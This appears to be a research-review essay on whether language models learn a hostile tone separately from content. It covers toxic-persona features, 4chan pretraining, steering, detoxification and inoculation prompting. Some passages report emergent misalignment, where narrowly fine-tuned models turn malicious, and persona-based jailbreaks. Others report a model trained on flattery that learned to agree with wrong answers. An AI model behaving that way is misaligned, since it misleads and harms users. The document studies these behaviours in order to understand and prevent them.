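Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, while using only a few at a time. It had 2.1 million features and used 64 for each token. They trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model because they expected the important representations to form in pretraining. They then ran GPT-4o on 44 open-ended prompts before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much more active each had become. They kept the ten features from the top 1,000 that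 most often caused harmful answers when added to the original model, at strengths that made no more than 10% of its answers incoherent. Subtracting these features from the harmful models reduced their misbehaviour.

The strongest feature in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) is called the "toxic persona". The text that activated it most consisted of quotations from morally questionable characters, including a wartime transcript of a German pilot cheerfully recalling attacks on a town and a fictional man promoting a foolproof method of seducing women. Both passages are contemptuous, but neither insults the person being addressed. In chatbot conversations, the feature responded to material that users had asked to be offensive and to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Jailbreaks that gave the model a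 new character activated it more than other kinds did. The feature therefore seems to track what kind of character is speaking more than how rudely they speak.

Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. One responds to long passages of deliberately bad advice, another to sarcastic reported speech, and a third to sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Many of the ten reflect properties shared across long stretches of a document, and they are often most active on words with no obvious connection to the concept. A marker of register should behave this way, because a register belongs to a text as a whole, but a marker of persona would behave much the same, so this pattern can't distinguish the two.

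Adding the toxic feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. When asked to design a religion, for instance, it proposed controlling other people's lives and called the followers "dumbasses". The feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, which is consistent with attitude and knowledge being separate. The feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors, perhaps because satire often consists of saying the opposite of what is true.

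Wang and colleagues selected features for causing harmful content and did not count rude wording, so their search would have discarded a feature that changed only the tone. The closest of the ten to a hostile register is a feature for scathing reviews, linked to words such as "pathetic", "dreadful" and "lousy". It made the final list because strengthening it produced harmful answers. GPT-4o may therefore connect contempt for a bad film with ill will in general. Steering may also simply disturb the model, since OpenAI notes that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument" and sometimes cuts answers short or makes them incoherent.

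The team also found a reason why harmful training would strengthen the toxic feature. When they added the feature to the original GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, the model became better at predicting the answers in every set of incorrect advice and worse at predicting those in nearly all the sets of correct advice. Fine-tuning reduces prediction errors, so it would tend to strengthen any feature that already reduces them. Repeating this measurement on forum insults, and on civil posts from the same forum, would show whether training on them should strengthen the toxic feature, the scathing reviewer feature or neither.

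This can't be assumed, because the incorrect advice was synthetic. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written data, such as code and answers to maths questions, the toxic feature was barely active. Some of these models still gave slightly incoherent and crude answers. When a user swore about a neighbour, one model trained on ordinary Python functions advised urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". Wang and colleagues think this has a different cause from emergent misalignment. But none of the human-written data was chosen for being hostile, so it is still unknown how the feature responds to real insults.

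### Pretraining on 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most closely tied to forum text, using text from the anonymous message board 4chan. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, they proposed that developers should sometimes leave toxic text in the pretraining data, because a model that has seen more of it may represent toxicity more distinctly and so be easier to detoxify.

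Their argument starts from the fact that a model knows far more concepts, or features, than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. They define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over every other feature *j*

Here each *v* is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of one feature. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others. At 1, it lies along the same line as another feature, so changing one also changes the other.

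Geometry sets a limit on how well any model can do. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, where *N* is larger than *M*, the most entangled feature has an entanglement of at least

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) · *M*))

Li and colleagues built a toy model with 12 features in four dimensions, for which the limit is √(8/44), or about 0.43. They also treat this as a minimum for the average, although the formula strictly applies to the most entangled feature. The features were sequences from three simple random processes, and the team varied how much of the training data came from one process. When that process was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of around 0.8.

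The likely reason is that keeping a rare feature separate barely improves a model's predictions. If hostile text makes up a tiny part of the data, the direction that represents hostility can overlap with the direction for a more common concept and cause few prediction errors. As hostile text becomes more frequent, the overlap causes more errors, and training moves the two directions apart. Steering the model away from hostility should then do less damage to the rest of its behavior.

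To test this on real text, the team trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, from scratch. They used the same filtered web text for every version, about 20 billion tokens, and varied how many posts they added from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. The team trained each version twice.

They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a text is toxic. The probes used text from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. The average probe was only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none, but probes on more of its components reached high accuracy. This supports the theory only indirectly, because a probe can detect toxicity in the activations even if the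 direction that represents it is mixed with other features, and Li and colleagues did not measure this entanglement in Olmo itself.

Next, they used the probes' directions to steer the models away from toxicity and had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. The scores below come from Perspective API and range from 0 to 100. The last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means steering has damaged its general ability.

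| Training data and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean text, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean text, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean text, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
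| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic. With steering, that model was less toxic than the clean one at every strength, but medium and strong steering damaged it more. The fairest comparison is therefore between settings with similar prediction loss. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model gave similar losses (2.88 and 2.85). At those settings, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, it did better on both at almost the same loss. The 4chan posts did help, but much of the benefit was specific to ToxiGen, the kind of text on which the team had trained the probes.

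Beyond 10% 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, although they stayed less toxic than the steered clean model. Preference training showed a similar pattern, with ToxiGen scores of 38.9 for the clean model, 27.5 with 10% 4chan text, 26.9 with 15% and 29.3 with 20%. Li and colleagues leave the reason for the reversal open and advise developers to find the best proportion by experiment. One possible reason is that the direction stops getting much clearer while the amount of toxicity to remove keeps growing.

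The toxicity direction also reflects content as well as tone. The team listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to it in two of their models. The list for the model trained with 4chan text included "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews". The clean model's list included "fool" and "hate", along with "Gay" and "rapper". In both models, the direction seems to mix contempt with the people that contemptuous writers tend to discuss. Steering away from it might make a model more courteous or make it avoid certain subjects, and a toxicity score would improve in either case.

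All of these tests used text continuation, so they provide little evidence about unrelated tasks. The team also did not train a comparison model on civil forum posts.

### Directions as gateways

In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper about which parts of a language model, if any, could count as minds, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) propose a reason why a single direction could influence so many kinds of answer. They argue that persona vectors act as gateways. On this view, a model has already learned many ways of responding to any question, including contradictory ones, and its position along a persona vector determines which of them it can use.

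Beckmann and Butlin's main argument is that a narrow training set contains too little to explain the range of behavior that follows. Training data made up of insecure code contains no malicious dinner invitations or medical advice, yet a model trained on it can produce both. The training can hardly have created those answers, so the model must have learned them earlier, and the training must have made them accessible. Beckmann and Butlin add that common fine-tuning methods can in effect add a fixed vector to a model's activations. If that vector points along a persona direction, fine-tuning does the same thing as steering. They also note that steering works best in the middle layers and has almost no effect in the late ones, as if the model's course were already set by then.

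If the proposal holds for tone, a model that has already learned in pretraining to be scornful in many kinds of text might become scornful in every task after further training on only a few thousand forum insults.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide a partial check on the gateway idea. They trained five chat models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed a regular pattern:

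Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ *α* + *β* · Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches rates close to 0% and 100% so that the points fall near a straight line. The slope *β* shows how much the behaviour on a new subject changes as the trained behaviour gets stronger. Roughly the same line fitted models from different families, and common adjustments, such as changing the length of training, mostly moved a model along it.

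Training only the last three layers, however, gave a lower slope than training only the first three (0.37 versus 0.63 in the medicine and home repairs example). This roughly fits the gateway proposal, because changes made after the gate should affect fewer kinds of answer. But when the team steered one of the models instead of training it, steering the middle layers produced unsafe answers most often, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that where steering works best does not directly explain how far a trained trait will spread. A gateway may still exist, but researchers can't locate it just by finding the most effective layer to steer.

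The other trait they studied was sycophancy, which is partly a manner of speaking. Unlike unsafe advice, it appeared on new subjects about as often as on the trained one, whichever layers they changed. They did not study rudeness, but if contempt behaves the same way, a contemptuous tone could spread across subjects more easily than bad advice does. However, the tests only covered advice on different topics, and going from a forum thread to a maths problem is a much bigger change than that.

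Some changes of attitude do not seem to pass through a gate of this sort. In the experiment with documents about exploitative users, Kumar and colleagues moved the distrustful model's activations back towards a more benevolent persona, but the model remained almost as distrustful as before. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from shallower roles. They cite research in which models convincingly played historical figures while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact, whereas emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly. A hostile register could be a role in this sense, in which the model writes with contempt but keeps its usual knowledge and values. Nobody has yet tested whether training on forum insults produces a persona or a shallower role.

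### From a direction to a separate register

Finding a direction for impoliteness in a model does not show that the model stores register separately from content, because the method for extracting persona vectors produces some direction for any two sets of text whose averages differ, such as recipes and tax forms. Steering is a better test, because a meaningless direction shouldn't reliably make answers ruder. *Tracing Persona Vectors* includes controls with random and shuffled directions. Zeng and colleagues ran no such controls, and they warn that successful steering does not mean a vector is the only or the complete representation of a trait.

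A direction can even strengthen a trait without representing it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports steering a model along one direction under two system prompts. When the prompt gave the model an evil persona, steering raised a judge's rating of its evilness from 3.14 to 4.9, but when the model played the ordinary Assistant, the rating stayed at 1.02, close to the minimum of 1, at every steering strength. The direction amplified whichever persona was active. If the researchers had tested only the evil persona, they could easily have concluded that the direction represented evil.

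A further difficulty is that the directions for different traits overlap. Beckmann and Butlin note that in the original persona vector experiments, the vectors for different traits shifted together during fine-tuning, and that OpenAI's features are not at right angles to one another either. Wang and colleagues found that their ten features were much more similar to each other than random features would be. The sarcastic ones were the most alike, though no two were equivalent. An "impolite" direction that overlaps with "evil" will partly reflect malice, and one that overlaps with "stupid person asking a question" will depend on the subject matter. Researchers working on style transfer face a similar problem when they try to keep content out of numerical representations of style.

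Most of the evidence for separation concerns rudeness and malice. Polite examples weakened steering towards one but not the other in OLMo-3, and gpt-oss would write impolite examples but not evil ones. This evidence does not show whether rudeness is also separate from factual accuracy. The judges in the persona vector experiments scored the trait and the coherence of each text, but did not check whether the ruder answers were still correct.

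A direct test could use pairs like the two code review comments described at the start. Steering along a direction that represents only register should turn "This function fails on an empty list" into the insulting version without changing the diagnosis. Changing the diagnosis but not the tone should leave the text at the same point along the direction. Passing both tests would show only that the model can vary its tone independently of what it says. Fine-tuning on hostile forum posts may still change tone and content together, because it trains the model to predict both.

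## Style transfer research on separating register from content

Text style transfer means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning, for example turning a casual message into a formal one or an insult into a civil complaint. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide which parts of a text are style and which are meaning, then check that only the style has changed. Researchers in this field have therefore spent years studying how much of a hostile sentence is wording rather than meaning, a question that experiments on hostile training data usually skip.

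### A hostile sentence and its polite version

Suppose a forum user writes, "Any clown who'd read the council's own report would know this stupid bike lane cost the baker half his customers." A polite rewrite might be, "According to the council's report, the bike lane cost the baker half his customers. I think it was a mistake."

| Part of the original | What it conveys | In the polite version |
|---|---|---|
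| The lane "cost the baker half his customers" | A factual claim | Unchanged |
| "the council's own report" | A source, and a hint that even the lane's supporters admit the damage | The source remains, but the hint is gone |
| "stupid" | Contempt, and the opinion that the lane was a bad idea | The opinion remains, as "a mistake" |
| "Any clown who'd read" the report "would know" | An insult, and an accusation that the other person hasn't read the report | Both are gone |

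Only "clown" is close to pure wording. The accusation of not having read the report is a claim that could be true or false. The rewrite could keep it by adding "You may not have seen the report", though that is weaker than what the user wrote. The contempt also shows what the user thinks of people who disagree. A forum moderator would be glad to lose that information, but someone studying public anger would want to keep it.

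Researchers usually score a rewrite on three criteria, which the survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) lists as content preservation, transfer accuracy and fluency. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, used typical versions of all three to evaluate rewrites of toxic comments:

- Style accuracy is 1 if a classifier calls the rewrite non-toxic and 0 if it does not.
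- Semantic similarity compares numerical representations of the original and the rewrite, with higher values for closer meanings.
- Fluency is 1 if another classifier finds the rewrite grammatically acceptable and 0 otherwise.

The joint score is the product of each sentence's scores for non-toxicity, similarity to the original and fluency, averaged over all sentences. An exact copy of an insult scores 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 because it is still toxic. A fluent, polite rewrite with a similarity of 0.8 scores 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

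### Separate codes for style and content

Pairs of sentences with the same meaning in different styles are hard to find, so early systems learned from unpaired sentences labeled by style. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) describes the approach that dominated at the time. One network, the encoder, turns a sentence into a list of numbers called a code. Another, the decoder, rebuilds the sentence from the code and a separate style label. To change the style, the user swaps the label.

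If the code also contains the style, the decoder can ignore the label. Developers therefore added a third network, the discriminator, to predict the style from the code, and trained the encoder to prevent it from doing so. This is called adversarial training because the two networks have opposing objectives. Once the discriminator did no better than chance, the code supposedly contained only content.

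Subramanian and colleagues tested this on a model of this kind, with positive or negative sentiment as the style. They trained versions with different penalties for letting the discriminator succeed. They then trained a new classifier, built exactly like the discriminator, on the finished codes. The two networks identified the sentiment with these accuracies:

| Strength of the penalty | Discriminator during training | New classifier afterwards |
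|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.45% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 75.47% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.63% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.75% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.89% | 85.2% |

With a penalty of 0.1, the discriminator did little better than chance, yet the new classifier was right 94.5% of the time, close to the 97.7% reached by a classifier that read the sentences themselves. The encoder had learned to defeat one particular discriminator but had left most of the sentiment information in the code. As Subramanian and colleagues point out, any classifier's success proves that the information is there, while a classifier that fails may just be weak or badly trained.

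The result is weaker evidence about rudeness than about sentiment, because an encoding that preserves the content of a restaurant review can hardly leave out whether the reviewer liked the food.

Subramanian and colleagues then stopped trying to encode style and content separately. Their system rewrites a sentence in another style and learns by trying to recover the original from the rewrite. It produced better text than systems that tried to separate the two, so a model can change style without storing it separately from content. However, the system sometimes changed the content too. In one example, a contented post about watching *Star Wars* by the Christmas tree became an annoyed one about watching *The Voice* at a computer. By 2021, the survey cited researchers who considered separation difficult and unnecessary.

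### A style code that learned grammar

The idea of separate codes has returned with larger models. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) wanted to find out which features of a text affect an outcome, such as which ways of describing a university course attract students. An instructor can change how a description is written but not what the course is about, so Wibisono and Wang needed to separate style from content.

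They first tested two existing style representations designed to depend less on topic. The test sentences were short reviews of a food or a drink, with positive or negative adjectives. A classifier using only the style representations could tell food from drink with 97% and 96% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Their own method trains a content code and a style code together. Texts with the same content should get similar content codes, texts with the same style should get similar style codes, and the two codes together should be enough to rebuild the original text. On the food and drink reviews, the method separated content from style almost perfectly. The content code predicted the type of item every time but the sentiment only 53% of the time, while the style code predicted the sentiment every time but the type of item only 52% of the time.

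The method did much worse on 20,000 real headlines from 18 news sites. For each headline, a Llama model wrote a paraphrase meant to keep the content but change the style, and a headline about university meant to keep the style but change the content. After training, the method could reconstruct headlines well from their codes, but what it learned as "style" was mostly grammatical structure. Wibisono and Wang combined the content of "Court rules NY Democrats gerrymandered district boundaries" with the style of a headline about the Dutch prime minister, and got "'Nodes' NYC courting's become last of state district judges." A story about Western Australians and their lettuce, in the style of a headline about investment funds, became "How to farm in Australian wildlife: Sexy New Zealand."

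Llama's instructions explain much of this. They required it to preserve the grammatical skeleton of each headline and did not mention tone, so the style code learned what the examples held constant. Wibisono and Wang blame supervision that was too narrow. The failure therefore suggests that a "style" code can capture something quite different from what its name implies. For example, a code trained on pairs of rude and polite posts in which the rude ones were always shorter might well learn length. The failure is poor evidence that a headline's tone cannot be separated from its content.

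Wibisono and Wang also prove that their method separates style from content completely if it meets all its training goals perfectly. The proof assumes that style and content vary independently. They say separation would be difficult or impossible if, for example, every positive review in a dataset were about food and every negative one about drink. Forum posts are closer to this case than the artificial reviews are, because people tend to be rude about particular subjects and opponents. This may be why the toxicity direction in the models trained with 4chan posts, described earlier, mixed contempt with the names of minority groups.

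### Three meanings of "separate"

The claim that a model keeps register separate from content can mean at least three things:

- Register is readable if a simple classifier can tell from the model's internal numbers whether a text is hostile.
- Register is changeable if someone can make a text more or less hostile without altering its facts, claims or advice.
- Register is learnable on its own if a model can pick up hostile wording from its training data without the attitudes that usually accompany it.

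It is easy to train a classifier to read style from a model's representations, but this does little to show that the model stores style separately from content. Subramanian and colleagues' classifier could read sentiment from codes that were supposed to exclude it, and the style representations indicated whether a review was about food. In both cases the information was present but mixed with something else. Subramanian and colleagues' rewriting system also shows that a style can be changed even when the model does not store it separately.

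A company that trains a model on forum posts should care most about whether the model can learn register separately from content. Removing an insult from a finished answer is useful, but it doesn't show what else the model learned from those posts along with the insults.

### Making toxic posts polite

The most direct evidence on changing a hostile register comes from detoxification, which means rewriting toxic text in civil language. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) describes how researchers collect human examples. One person rewrites a toxic sentence politely, another checks that the meaning is the same, and a third checks that the result is no longer offensive. The rewriter can skip a sentence that has no non-toxic version. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) also reports that some toxic texts cannot be made non-toxic without changing their meaning.

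The examples therefore favour sentences whose rudeness is easy to remove. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) goes further by limiting the task to vulgar or profane language and leaving out deep insults and hatred of people or groups. Its annotators started with 3,521 toxic German sentences and detoxified 1,103. The target was probably about 1,000 per language, since the totals for all five languages are close to that, so the other two thirds were not necessarily impossible to detoxify.

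Even on this favourable material, systems tend to trade politeness against meaning. Yu and colleagues tested several on 671 sentences from a set of human rewrites called ParaDetox. Scores are out of 100:

| Source of the rewrites | Style accuracy | Similarity to the original | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 95.53 | 77.33 | 88.23 | 65.36 |
| YOPO | 82.27 | 89.40 | 87.03 | 62.56 |
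| DetoxLLM | 95.38 | 59.15 | 97.62 | 54.70 |
| Yu and colleagues' version of Llama 3.1 8B | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 |

DetoxLLM learned from ChatGPT's rewrites, which often rephrase the whole sentence. It removed nearly all the toxicity but lost much of the meaning. YOPO stayed close to the original text but left more of the toxicity.

Yu and colleagues trained their own model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for non-toxic text and for similarity to the original. It scored higher than the human annotators on both measures, but this doesn't show that it preserved meaning better than they did. Its training rewarded much the same qualities that the test measures, and a person who rephrases a sentence freely can lose similarity points while keeping the meaning.

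Similarity scores can miss differences in how well rewrites preserve meaning, as some of the example rewrites in the instructions to models show. One removes the swearing from a sentence about people doing as they like and leaves the claim almost unchanged. Another rewrites an accusation that the Catholic church is more welcoming to an unrepentant serial rapist than to a married gay man. The polite version, "The church is full of unrighteous people", drops the comparison and makes a different accusation.

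In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) studied the same trade-off with human readers. A Qwen model rewrote each of 60 sentences twice, once told to change only the words marked as harmful and once allowed to rewrite the whole sentence. Thirty-one people compared the two versions without knowing which was which. The free rewrite won on 39 sentences and the narrow edit on 15, with no clear winner on the other six.

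People who preferred a narrow edit mostly said that the free rewrite changed too much (42%) or that the narrow edit kept the meaning better (27%). Those who preferred a free rewrite mostly said that the narrow edit left too much of the harm in place (36%) or that the free rewrite was less toxic (29%). So replacing the offensive words often didn't remove the attack, and removing the attack often changed what the writer was saying.

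The narrow edit narrowly beat the free rewrite on the more severe sentences, 14 to 13, but lost 26 to 1 on the milder ones. Perhaps hostility in the milder sentences depended less on particular words, although Park did not validate the two categories and does not claim to know the cause.

Automatic scores could not settle which method was better, because the result depended largely on how similarity and the drop in toxicity were weighted. On 30 of the sentences, the narrow edit won 86.7% of the comparisons when only similarity counted and 23.3% when only the drop in toxicity counted. Two versions of GPT-4o, used as judges on all 60 sentences, matched people's overall preference for free rewrites but missed the difference between milder and more severe sentences.

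Newer commercial models seem to preserve meaning fairly well. In *AraDetox* (2026), human raters found that between 86.25% and 92.57% of GPT and Gemini rewrites of Arabic posts preserved the meaning, including the original claims, targets and stance. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) adds a separate check on emotional tone, because a rewrite can keep the topic of an angry post while removing the writer's anger.

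### Changing tone by analysis or by steering

Detoxification systems mostly learn what counts as polite from examples. Yang and Carpuat instead prompted a model to describe the register of a sample text explicitly, then rewrite another text in that register. The description uses Biber's dimensions of register, a framework based on which linguistic features tend to occur together. They tested the method on imitating Reddit authors, changing formality and simplifying medical abstracts, mainly with a small Llama model.

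An earlier method has the model describe the sample's style in its own words, such as "clear, concise, persuasive, intelligent". Register analysis changed the style about as much as this method and a simple request to imitate the sample, or more, and preserved the meaning considerably better. This is probably because a model told to be persuasive may add new arguments, which it has no reason to do when told to use fewer pronouns. None of the tests involved hostility, but the result suggests that vague descriptions of style cause some of the changes in content.

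Researchers can also change tone by steering. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) computes its vectors in much the same way as the persona vectors described earlier. One of its styles is joy, so here too the style of writing is hard to separate from what the writer feels.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, controlled for content more carefully. They used GPT-4o to create 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o then described each outcome eight times, once in each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and once for each of four audiences, from specialists to children. This produced 3,536 texts that varied the tone while keeping the event the same.

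The team subtracted each model's activations for the bad outcome from those for the good one. Averaged over many events, these differences pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the tone, with cosine similarities between 0.953 and 0.975 in versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. But for a single pair of texts, removing this shared direction left 83–91% of the difference's length, and some of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. The models therefore represented good and bad outcomes somewhat differently in formal and casual texts, so they did not fully separate what happened from how the text described it.

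Steering worked despite the overlap. The team asked Llama to describe an event in one tone and steered it towards another. A GPT-4o judge found that the steered sentence matched the intended tone better than a control output in 92.8% of 608 comparisons. Of the 152 steered sentences, 150 kept the event's good or bad outcome.

Du and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that tone can be changed, but they covered only mild tones in single sentences. To check that content was preserved, they tested only whether the outcome was still good or bad, so a sentence with a wrong detail could have passed. They also did not test contempt, which would be harder because it adds a judgement about someone.

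An example from Wibisono and Wang shows that formality and hostility can change separately. They shifted the numerical representations of informal comments towards formality and converted them back to text. This improved the grammar and punctuation of one comment but kept the insult, changing "umm no stop asking dumb questions!" to "Humpty, no. Stop asking stupid questions."

### Learning a style without its usual content

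Rewriting experiments start with a text whose content is already fixed. Training on a person's or a forum's posts is different, because the model sees only finished posts, in which content and wording arrive together. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, express the problem as a formula. In a simplified form, it is

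P(text | author) = Σ P(content | author) × P(text | content, author), summed over all possible contents.

The first factor on the right describes what an author tends to write about, and the second describes how the author would express it. A model trained on the author's texts can improve its predictions by learning either. A model trained on posts from a hostile forum could learn that members hold harsh opinions, that they express ordinary opinions harshly, or both.

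One team tried to make a model learn mainly the register of its training passages rather than their content. They had a language model restate each passage as plain, neutral statements, and trained a small add-on to Llama 3.1 8B on those statements. They used the activation directions this add-on relied on most as an estimate of where the content was represented, and blocked those directions while training a new add-on on the original passages.

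They tested the method on 30 literary authors, asking for passages in an author's style about a given subject. The scores below are out of 100, and lower overlap means less copying from the training texts:

| Training method | Similarity to the author's style | Keeps to the requested subject | Overlap with the training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.34 | 59.63 | 47.18 |
| Content directions blocked | 55.08 | 68.16 | 27.42 |
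| Content directions blocked, after brief ordinary training | 54.10 | 39.23 | 45.64 |

The last row is the most relevant to forum training. Brief ordinary training on the authors' passages barely changed how well the model imitated their style, but made it much more likely to drift from the requested subject. The model had apparently learned what these authors wrote about along with how they wrote, and blocking the content directions afterwards did not undo this.

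The experiment used software to judge both style and content, and the team note that they lacked a dataset in which different authors express the same content. An author's favourite subjects are also not the same as an attitude. Still, if a model absorbs plots and characters while learning a novelist's style, it could plausibly absorb contempt for particular people while learning how people on a forum write. Hunter's attempt to teach a model to swear without insults is a closer parallel, since the model became rude to its user anyway.

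The reverse approach keeps the content of hostile text and discards the wording. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), Shao, Wang and colleagues had Qwen models rewrite a collection of hate speech in non-toxic language while staying close to its meaning, then trained other models on the result. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations by GPT-2 XL was toxic fell from 0.42 to 0.18. The toxicity classifier that scored these continuations had also helped select the rewrites, so some of the improvement may be specific to it.

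A larger problem is that rewriting a hateful claim in polite language leaves the claim intact. Shao and colleagues mainly measured toxicity, language ability and performance on other tasks, measures that would not show whether the models had come to accept what the rewritten texts said. Kumar and colleagues trained models on documents written in an even tone, and the models still learned to distrust people. Cleaning a dataset's wording may therefore make an attitude harder to see without preventing models from learning it.

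### Why register and content separate only partly

Biber and Conrad's work in linguistics gives a reason to expect this mixed result. They tie the features of a register to their function in its situation, and hostile features have functions too. In the bike lane example, "Any clown who'd read the council's own report" lowers the opponent's standing in front of other readers and presents the claim as beyond dispute, so a rewrite that removes the phrase also removes part of the argument.

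Some hostile features are easier to separate from content than others. A swear word used for emphasis often conveys nothing about anyone, so deleting it barely changes the content. Mockery needs a target and something to mock, and condescension implies that the reader knows less than the writer. Both involve claims about people, so changing them changes the content at least slightly.

If a model learns hostile features together with their functions, the features should appear mainly where those functions are useful, so contempt should spread more readily to a code review than to a maths problem. But a model could learn the features without their functions. Wibisono and Wang's style code captured the grammar of headlines but not when journalists use it, and a model that learned insults this way could put them anywhere.

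## Attempts to prevent or remove a hostile tone

Developers have tried to prevent or remove a hostile tone by filtering hostile text out of the training data, training models to prefer civil answers, and changing how the training prompt describes the situation. The last method should change where insults later appear if the model learned them as something people write in a particular situation. Whether each method works can also help show how the model learned the tone.

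### Asking for rudeness during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a counterintuitive technique. During fine-tuning, the developer adds to each prompt an instruction to show the behaviour the model should not acquire. People then use the finished model without that instruction.

One of their experiments used replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The team kept 24,000 post-reply pairs in which the reply was both persuasive and toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool gave the replies an average harassment score of 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a version of Claude rated their persuasiveness at 5.82 out of 10.

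The team then trained Qwen-2-7B, a base model, to write these replies. The ordinary prompt was "Write a response to this post:" followed by the post. In the inoculated versions, the prompt included a request for hostility, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post:". Each result is an average over five training runs.

The baseline was fairly demanding because the model, though trained with ordinary prompts, was told at test time to be nice and respectful. Four of the five inoculation prompts, which asked for rudeness during training, produced models with lower harassment scores than this baseline. The prompt that failed asked for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API", which may not have suggested rudeness to a small base model. Unrelated instructions, such as a request to write in English, worked less well than the four successful prompts.

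Prompts that made the untrained model more hostile also tended to protect better, with a correlation of 0.69. The calculation includes neutral and unrelated prompts, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between those prompts and the rude ones. But the strongly worded requests did protect better than the weaker ones. Persuasiveness did not fall, and it rose slightly with the four successful prompts, perhaps because the judge found less toxic replies more convincing.

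The test prompts were also Change My View posts, so the result shows little about transfer. The model was doing the task it had practised and was not tested on unrelated ones, such as writing a work email or a proof. It also had no polite Assistant character that the insults could damage.

### An insult that the prompt explains

The usual explanation is that, without the added instruction, the model can predict insulting replies better only by becoming ruder in general. With the instruction, a model that follows instructions already predicts an insult, so training changes it less. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, describes this as making the trait less surprising. On this account, a tone prompted by the instruction need not become the model's default.

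Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a rough formula. For hostility, it is

change under ordinary prompts = *k* × (hostility of the training replies − hostility the instruction already produces)

Here *k* is the share of what the model learns under the training prompt that carries over to ordinary prompts. For example, an untrained model might score 0.05 for harassment under an ordinary prompt and 0.30 when told to be mean, while the training replies average 0.36. If *k* is 0.9, training with the mean prompt adds 0.9 × (0.36 − 0.30), or about 0.05, for a final score of about 0.10. Training with the ordinary prompt would raise the score to 0.36, because the training and test prompts would be the same. If the mean prompt made the untrained model more hostile than the training replies, the formula predicts that training with it would make the model more polite than before.

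Researchers tested on GPT-4.1 mini whether asking for a quality in the training prompts keeps a model from learning it, using milder qualities than hostility. When the training answers were both playful and brief, asking for brevity kept the model from learning to be brief but left nearly all the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness blocked the empathy as well. A request for a playful answer already tends to produce a warmer one, so the instruction accounted for both qualities. Asking for a mean reply probably also makes it blunter and more critical, so a developer who used this method to prevent contempt might also keep the model from learning frank criticism.

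The most useful result on register comes from an experiment on flattery. Researchers trained Gemma 2B on maths conversations in which the assistant praised the user and confirmed an answer that was always correct. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Training with prompts that asked for praise reduced the model's praise but not its agreement, whereas training with most prompts that said the user was right reduced its agreement. Since praise is mostly wording and agreement is content, this is some of the better evidence that a model can learn a manner of speaking separately from the judgement that usually comes with it. The experiment used one small model, though, and contempt may be harder to separate from a low opinion of the reader than praise is from a high one.

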